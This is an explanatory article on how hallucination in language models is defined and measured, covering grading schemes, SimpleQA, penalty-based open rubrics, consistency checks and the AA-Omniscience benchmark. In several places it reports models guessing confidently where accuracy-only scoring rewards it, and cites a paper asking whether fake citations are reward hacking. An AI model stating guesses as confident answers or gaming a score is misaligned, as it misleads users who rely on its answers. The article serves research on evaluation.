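# Measuring hallucination in language models with several metrics: accuracy, abstention, false premises, grounding and stability

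## What counts as a hallucination, and how answers are counted

A large language model, such as the one inside ChatGPT or Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Researchers call it hallucination when a model's output is false, or strays from a document the user supplied, yet reads as fluently as the rest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question, giving a plausible but incorrect answer instead of admitting uncertainty. Other researchers use the word more broadly or more narrowly, so two published "hallucination rates" may not be comparable.

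### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after the string "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the software picks one of these words at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the string and runs the model again.

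A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the word "Charles" is a likely continuation, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. The model doesn't look the fact up unless its developers have connected a search tool. If the training text contains little about an author, the probability may be spread over several plausible names, and the model will still pick one of them.

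The draw is also the plainest reason why one question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory never vary. In practice it does, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total.

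Such a small difference can matter only where two options are almost equally likely, according to *M-GATE* (2026), but everything the model writes afterwards depends on which one it picks. An early divergence can grow most in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect in two older, small models. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time, though many of those differences may be only in wording. Rephrasing the question is a larger disturbance because it changes the input, and so may change every probability that follows.

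### True and supported are different things

The word "hallucination" tends to blur the difference between a false statement and one that its source does not support. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that has to summarise a news passage about Taylor Swift. The passage mistakenly names her best-selling record as *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989*. A summary that repeats "1988" is supported by the passage but false, while one that silently corrects the title to "1989" is true but unsupported.

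A claim is factual if it is true, and grounded if a particular source supports it, whether the user supplied that source or the model cited it. Which property matters depends on the task. A summary of a contract should be grounded in the contract, even where the contract contains mistakes, while an answer to a question about an album's name should be factual.

Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage the source document did not support, even a true one. Once models began answering from memory, without a source document, the word came to cover factual errors as well. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock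 Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher on general question answering might not.

They propose that every test specify what counts as true, what information the model is given, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. A response then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In the Swift case, "1989" is the hallucination if the passage takes precedence, and "1988" is if real-world fact does. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is not hallucinating under that definition.

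The choice of definition can change the results substantially. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had human annotators mark up summaries by ten models, choosing summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The annotators labelled content "benign" if the source did not support it but it was reasonable or true and a reader might welcome it. When Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had one, and the model ranked fourth. When they added the disputed and benign cases, the figure rose to 84%, and the model fell to a tie for seventh. The summaries were deliberately hard cases, so these percentages mean little outside the test.

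Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues argue for this distinction because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it.

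From here on, a hallucination is a claim that a model gives as an answer and that is either false or unsupported by the source it was supposed to rely on. An "I don't know" is never a hallucination, though it can be another kind of failure.

### Five properties to measure

A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another, so researchers build separate tests. Each invented question below tests one property.

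| Property | Question | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | In what year did the Suez Canal open? | 1869. | 1859. |
| Correct abstention | My train leaves at 9:40. When does it arrive? | I can't tell without knowing the route or the journey time. | It arrives at 11:25. |
| False-premise resistance | Why did Norway leave the European Union? | Norway has never been a member. | Mainly because of a dispute over fishing rights. |
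| Grounding | What does this leaflet tell visitors? (It gives opening hours and no prices.) | The museum opens from 10 to 5 and closes on Mondays. | The museum opens from 10 to 5, closes on Mondays and lets children in free. |
| Stability | Which is longer, the Rhine or the Elbe? Then, separately: Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine? | The Rhine. Then: No. | The Rhine. Then: Yes. |

Abstention means declining to answer, which includes asking for missing information. Abstaining is correct when nobody could answer the question as it stands, as with the train question, and also when an answer exists but the model would have got it wrong. Over-abstention is the error of declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. Any test that rewards abstention has to check for this error, because a model that declined every question would never state a falsehood but would be useless.

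The Norway question rests on a false assumption. As with the train question, the model should not answer directly, but here a good response also corrects the user's mistake, which a bare "I don't know" would not do. In the leaflet case, the response is bad because the leaflet does not mention free admission for children, even though the museum may well offer it.

Stability does not show that an answer is true, since a model can pick the Elbe under both wordings and be wrong both times. Rewording can still help diagnose an error, and Kim and colleagues base their classification on it. If rephrasing the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings produces the correct answer without adding a hint, they consider the knowledge accessible and call the original error a semantic illusion. If none of these changes produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, they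 call the error a confabulation, which probably needs outside information or retraining to fix. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases. An eleventh can still change a label, but only from confabulation to illusion, because one correct answer is enough to show that the knowledge was accessible.

### The tally

For short questions with known answers, evaluators usually sort the responses into a few categories and count how many fall into each. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories and illustrates them with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less detailed than the question required. "28.0" is wrong. "I'm not certain", with a suggestion to consult a table, is an abstention.

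The symbols *c*, *p*, *w* and *a* stand for the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained responses, and *N* is their sum. For example, a hypothetical model is asked 100 questions and gets 48 correct, 2 partly correct and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20.

| Rate | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 48 / 100 = 48% |
| Error rate | *w* / *N* | 30 / 100 = 30% |
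| Coverage (share of questions attempted) | (*c* + *p* + *w*) / *N* | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *p* + *w*) | 48 / 80 = 60% |

Accuracy is the product of the last two rates (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48), so models that behave differently can have the same accuracy. A model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 48 right and 52 wrong would match the first model's accuracy but give 22 more false answers.

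None of the four rates is called the "hallucination rate", and papers define that phrase differently. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, which for the invented model is 30 out of 52, or 58%. Bang and colleagues use almost the same phrase for wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, which is 30 out of 80, or 38%. A newcomer would probably expect the figure to be 30%.

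### Who decides which box

The grader is the person or model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns the response one label. Most tests with thousands of questions use another language model as the grader and give it written instructions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a ChatGPT model to grade OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They read 300 of the model's gradings and disagreed with two, but this was not a formal study.

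Much of a grader's instructions deals with borderline answers. A version of the SimpleQA prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If that answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k pass because they round to 120k, but 113k fails. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst), and a response that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored is marked incorrect. Kim and colleagues would classify a low-confidence wrong answer as expressed uncertainty, so a model that hedges a lot will look worse under one scheme than the other.

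Incomplete answers cause a similar problem. Another SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year of an album's gold certification, and the answer is October 23, 2018. Read literally, Wei and colleagues' definitions make the response "October 2018" "not attempted", because it omits part of the reference answer but contradicts none of it. Jackson and colleagues' scheme would presumably make it partly correct. The shorter grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers under "incorrect". The model's error rate therefore depends on the grading scheme, even when its responses are the same.

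### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography or a report does not fit a single category, because it can contain both true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of individual sentences by the ChatGPT of that time mixed supported and unsupported information. They introduced a procedure that breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a source. Later tests of long answers have built on this procedure.

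The invented sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The last claim is false because one prize was in chemistry. Scoring each claim separately gives the sentence 3 out of 4, or 75%, while all-or-nothing grading gives it zero.

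Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-generated list of the claims in each biography, and other annotators then discarded irrelevant claims and checked the rest against English Wikipedia. A response's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it did not decline. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that looks up relevant passages and has a language model judge each claim. Its estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

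The method assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally, so a wrong birthplace counts the same as a wrong hobby. Extracting the claims also takes judgement. Liu and colleagues warn against rewriting "X is likely true" as "X is true", because that would make a hedged statement an error. They recommend marking a claim as unknown if nobody can evaluate it.

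FActScore measures grounding, as defined above, using Wikipedia as an imperfect proxy for the truth. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine. For 7 of them, the evidence was the page as a whole, often just the fact that it didn't mention the claim. One was a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which may well be true.

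The score also covers only what the model writes. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and Min and colleagues presume that this helped its score of 58%. A model that states only two safe facts about each person could score higher than one that writes a full and mostly accurate page.

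## SimpleQA: why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Plain accuracy has the opposite fault to FActScore. It scores both abstentions and wrong answers as zero, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. Much of the debate about this fault has used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes as short and fact-seeking.

Each SimpleQA question has only one correct answer. One asks for the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, human workers supplied the questions and OpenAI chose ones that were difficult for GPT-4. An error rate on SimpleQA is therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs in everyday use. At the launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview answered only around 40% of the questions correctly, according to heise online's *SimpleQA*.

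Wei and colleagues intended SimpleQA to measure more than accuracy. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it is not confident. They also asked models to state their confidence, and The Decoder reported that every model's accuracy was lower than its stated confidence.

Google later made a smaller version, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 questions. According to Epoch AI, politics is its largest topic, at 18% of questions, and questions asking for a date, a person or a number each make up about a fifth. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* documents a public implementation of both tests that reports an F-score alongside the usual rates. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, so it stays closer to the lower of the two.

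### Two models with almost the same accuracy

In a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's smaller models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (GPT-5-mini below), on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are their figures, and the other three are calculated from them. The net score is accuracy minus error rate.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
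|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini (24% against 22%), but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers (75% against 26%). If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the two models tie when 24 − 75*L* = 22 − 26*L*, or at about *L* = 0.04. Any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

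Both net scores are negative, so a model that declined all 4,326 questions would score higher, at zero. But GPT-5-mini correctly answered more than a fifth of a set of very hard questions, which is a reason not to treat the net score as a measure of usefulness.

### When a guess pays

Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

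*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the model should answer when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). This value is the confidence threshold, *t*.

The table shows this for four penalties and three guesses. The first guess comes from an example by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model that doesn't know someone's birthday picks a date and has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

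| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score, *p* = 1/365 | Expected score, *p* = 60% | Expected score, *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

At *L* = 0 the expected score is *p*, which is never below zero, so even the birthday guess is worth making. Over thousands of questions, such guesses raise a model's place on the leaderboard. At *L* = 9, a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

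Evaluators can create the same incentives by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should again answer only when *p* exceeds *t*. More generally, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that any three scores for correct, abstained and wrong reduce to a single threshold, as long as an abstention scores less than a correct answer and no less than a wrong one. The threshold is the difference between the scores for abstaining and being wrong, divided by the difference between the scores for being correct and being wrong.

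Human exams have long used penalties of this kind. One of the prompts in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, deducts 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *N* options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, so a blind guess has an expected score of 1/4 − (1/3 × 3/4) = 0. But the threshold for answering is only 25%, so answering on a weak hunch still raises the expected score.

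The F-score only weakly discourages guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. One more attempt, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the expected score whenever *p* is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower for weaker models. GPT-5-mini, with an F-score of 30%, would gain on average from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right.

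### What popular tests do with "I don't know"

A scoring rule affects models only if developers care about the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that they do, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models by headline results, which are mostly accuracy figures. A technique that makes a model say it doesn't know may therefore lower the model's score and never be used in a released model.

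To see how common the problem is, they examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards. Five make up the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a large evaluation project: MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), Omni-MATH, IFEval (following instructions) and WildBench (replies to real user chats). The Open LLM Leaderboard shares three of these and adds BBH, MuSR and the hardest problems from MATH. The last two tests, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level questions, each have their own leaderboard.

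Only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error cannot replace a measure of hallucination. If a model always gives 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when every answer is wrong and 100% when every answer is right.

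The survey is small and describes mid-2025. Updates to the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped that year. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which reward abstention. In one question from its bias test BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of an explosion, and the correct answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. Some newer scores also penalise errors, including the one in AA-Omniscience, which uses *L* = 1. Still, the ten tests include several that OpenAI and Google regularly report for new models, so the finding covers the scores that get the most attention.

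### Putting the rule in the question

The article proposes open rubrics, in which evaluators state in the prompt how the test scores errors and abstentions. For *L* = 1, they could add to each question that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For *L* = 0, they could tell the model to make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to change the popular tests themselves this way, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside so many accuracy scores.

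They favour stating the rule because the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model has to guess the penalty as well as the answer.

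They reran the two small models to show the effect. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. These rates differ somewhat from those in the post, but the pattern is the same. With the open rubric for *L* = 0, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

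The rerun also gives a rough check on whether GPT-5-mini was right to abstain. Under the open rubric, it attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it answered originally. Most of its abstentions were therefore correct, though it also declined a few questions it could have answered correctly.

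### Sampling two answers

The main experiment tests whether a scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. With this technique, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; if not, it abstains.

Disagreement is a useful warning because a model that lacks a fact often makes up a different answer each time. In the earlier preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

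They ran all of SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In each cell below, the first number is the average score of the model's single answers and the second is its score with the consistency check. "Closed" means the prompt contained only the question.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
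|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rates, to within a point or so. The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok 4's from 47% to 15% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 30% to 20%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of 3 to 13 points and might drop the technique. In most of the remaining errors, the model presumably gave the same wrong answer twice.

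The check raises every model's score in both open columns, and Kalai and colleagues report the same result at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. They conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage its adoption. The table supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because the check also raises every score in the closed column at *L* = 1. The penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. By the same arithmetic as before, the check leaves the score unchanged at a penalty between about 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the model.

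At *L* = 0, an abstaining check could only lose points, so the experimenters replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains of 1 or 2 points there therefore come from choosing between answers, not from abstaining. The open rubric lets a developer use one system under both rules, since the system guesses when the prompt asks for a guess and abstains when it states a penalty.

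Stating the rule in the prompt also helps without the check. At *L* = 1, it raises the score of Grok 4's single answers from 0.02 to 0.22 and that of GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The differences between models mean less, because the experimenters used default settings and did not equalise costs. One model's identity is also slightly uncertain, because the article names GPT-5, while *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 with the same total cost of $2,778.56.

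### Errors that begin in pretraining

Scoring cannot be the only cause of hallucination, because models make things up before anyone has scored them. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces errors even if the training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

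The model may well remember facts that appeared only once in its training text. They matter because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many questions will probably concern birthdays that it never mentioned. A model that answers with a date, rather than "I don't know", as often as the text does has to invent dates for those people.

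The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *K* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates as likely and their frequency in the training text. The third term lowers the floor by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and by about half a point with a billion.

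The proof assumes that every question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it. It also assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, but later training can raise it by teaching the model to abstain, so the floor does not apply to a finished chatbot. The proof also does not explain every kind of hallucination. Models have often invented references to published work, even though such references usually appear many times in the training text, which would imply a low floor. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way neural networks store such details may be the cause.

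### Who chooses the penalty?

The article proposes testing models at several values of *L* rather than recommending one. This shows whether they adjust to the stakes but leaves a leaderboard without a single number. The choice of *L* can change which model scores higher. In the open columns above, GPT-5's single answers score a point higher than Grok 4's at *L* = 0 and 4 points lower at *L* = 1. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also proposes a range of thresholds, and a separate score for the quality of the confidence that models state when they answer.

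I would put more weight on another difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge: users rarely state a confidence threshold.

A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and guess otherwise. It would score well under every open rubric but still mislead people in ordinary conversation. To test for this, evaluators need to leave the rule out of the prompt and choose a penalty themselves, which requires the judgement that open rubrics were supposed to avoid. A developer would need tests both with and without a stated rule, because they measure different things.

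Even a well-chosen penalty applies only to answers that fit one of three categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess", which may be what a user wants.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But without the consistency check, all four models had negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though the prompt had told it to answer only when its confidence was above that level.

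*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models under a range of penalties for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where the best policy was to abstain often. Their decisions matched the best policy fairly well at penalties of 5 or less and much worse at 10 or more. The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose, so they probably matched the best policy at low penalties only because answering happened to be the right choice there.

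Wording may explain part of the disagreement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 four-option questions, with instructions to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. A prompt used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. They kept the most effective wording for the main experiment. That is reasonable for studying how confidence works, but choosing a prompt this way would inflate a model's score on a leaderboard.

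A rise in abstention is also weak evidence that a model has understood the rule. The model might abstain more often just because the prompt mentions abstaining, without identifying the questions on which its chance of being right is below the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines this distinction using the *Nature* article's prompts and a set of open models. The experiment includes two paraphrases of the 75% rule, versions with point penalties, and a follow-up question about how likely the model's answer is to be correct. The paper also corrects an error in the preprint, which printed a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold where the formula gives 3. An open rubric with that error would state one threshold and score answers by another.

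### How much do incentives explain?

The most direct challenge to the article's argument is *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which responds to the 2025 version. It argues that a language model must always produce a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one. On this view, a model can only do what OpenAI calls guessing, and incentives change the style of its output but not the need to produce it.

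The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. In the SimpleQA rerun, a short instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63% to 1.5%. By the estimate above, the questions it had declined were far harder for it than those it had answered. Something in the model tracks, at least roughly, what it is likely to get right. The objection is stronger where that signal fails, since a confidently mistaken model will answer under any sensible penalty for errors.

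*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the more moderate view that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and scoring that rewards guessing amplifies it. This is close to the *Nature* article's account of pretraining. The size of the amplification remains an open question, which the *Nature* article does not measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. It compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both, but the honest response differs.

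The article's figures don't fit the strongest form of its claim, that models are "always in exam mode". Without any rule in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it never to abstain. GPT-5-mini also scored several points lower by default than when told never to abstain. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently released models that do not maximize accuracy on this test. But Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 declined only about 1%, 7% and 4% of the questions, as one would expect if accuracy scores had influenced their development.

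None of this shows what would happen if the leaderboards changed. The two-sample experiment shows which scores a technique would raise, but the claim that those scores would affect developers' decisions rests on a plausible argument about how companies behave. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen such decisions up close. Experiments that train models with error penalties test how the reward affects a model's behaviour, not how leaderboards affect developers.

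## AA-Omniscience: accuracy and abstention in one score

AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models. Jackson and colleagues released it in November 2025. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and models must answer from memory, without a search tool or documents. The topics fall into six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people increasingly use language models and need exact facts. Together, these fields account for 44% of US wages.

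### Writing, asking and grading the questions

A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer is a fact about the document rather than Python.

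Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard, so low scores are partly a result of selection, as they are on SimpleQA. They also acknowledge that GPT-5's role in writing the questions may favour OpenAI's models.

The prompt names the topic and asks for just the answer. It adds that a model that doesn't know, or needs more context, should make that clear, because this is better than a wrong answer. This is only part of an open rubric, because the prompt doesn't state how much worse an error is than an abstention. A model could therefore reasonably follow the instruction by answering at 20% confidence or by answering only at 90%.

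A second model then gives each response one of the test's four labels. At launch, this grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. Each tested model answers every question once, because repeated runs barely changed the net scores of a sample of models.

The grading instructions are more lenient toward hedging than SimpleQA's. In one example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The response is "I don't know", followed by Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is correct, but the grader should still record an abstention. A model can therefore suggest possible answers without risking a point, as long as "I don't know" comes first.

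The grading instructions are less consistent about what counts as partly correct. As on SimpleQA, a number passes if it rounds to the reference answer, so 100.2 million is correct for 100 million. But if the reference answer is 28 million, 28.1 million counts as only partly correct, because it gives more detail than the question required. And "1.5" is wrong when the answer is software version 1.5.0, since version numbers must match exactly. These rulings affect the result because partly correct answers score zero and wrong ones lose a point.

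### Three figures from one tally

With *c*, *p*, *w* and *a* again standing for correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained responses, and *N* for their sum, the test reports accuracy and two further figures:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100. A score of zero means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The penalty of *L* = 1 implies a confidence threshold of 50%, though the prompt does not include that number.

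Jackson and colleagues intend the hallucination rate to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Since the denominator is everything except the correct answers, a reader can recover the ordinary error rate from the two published percentages:

error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

### From the launch to version 1.1

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table come from Jackson and colleagues. The error rates, and all the net scores except the first, are calculated from those rounded figures.

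| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 scored about ten points lower because it guessed more often instead of abstaining. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

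The ranking also changed with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the sciences. A law firm and a hospital could therefore sensibly choose different models. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in the sciences.

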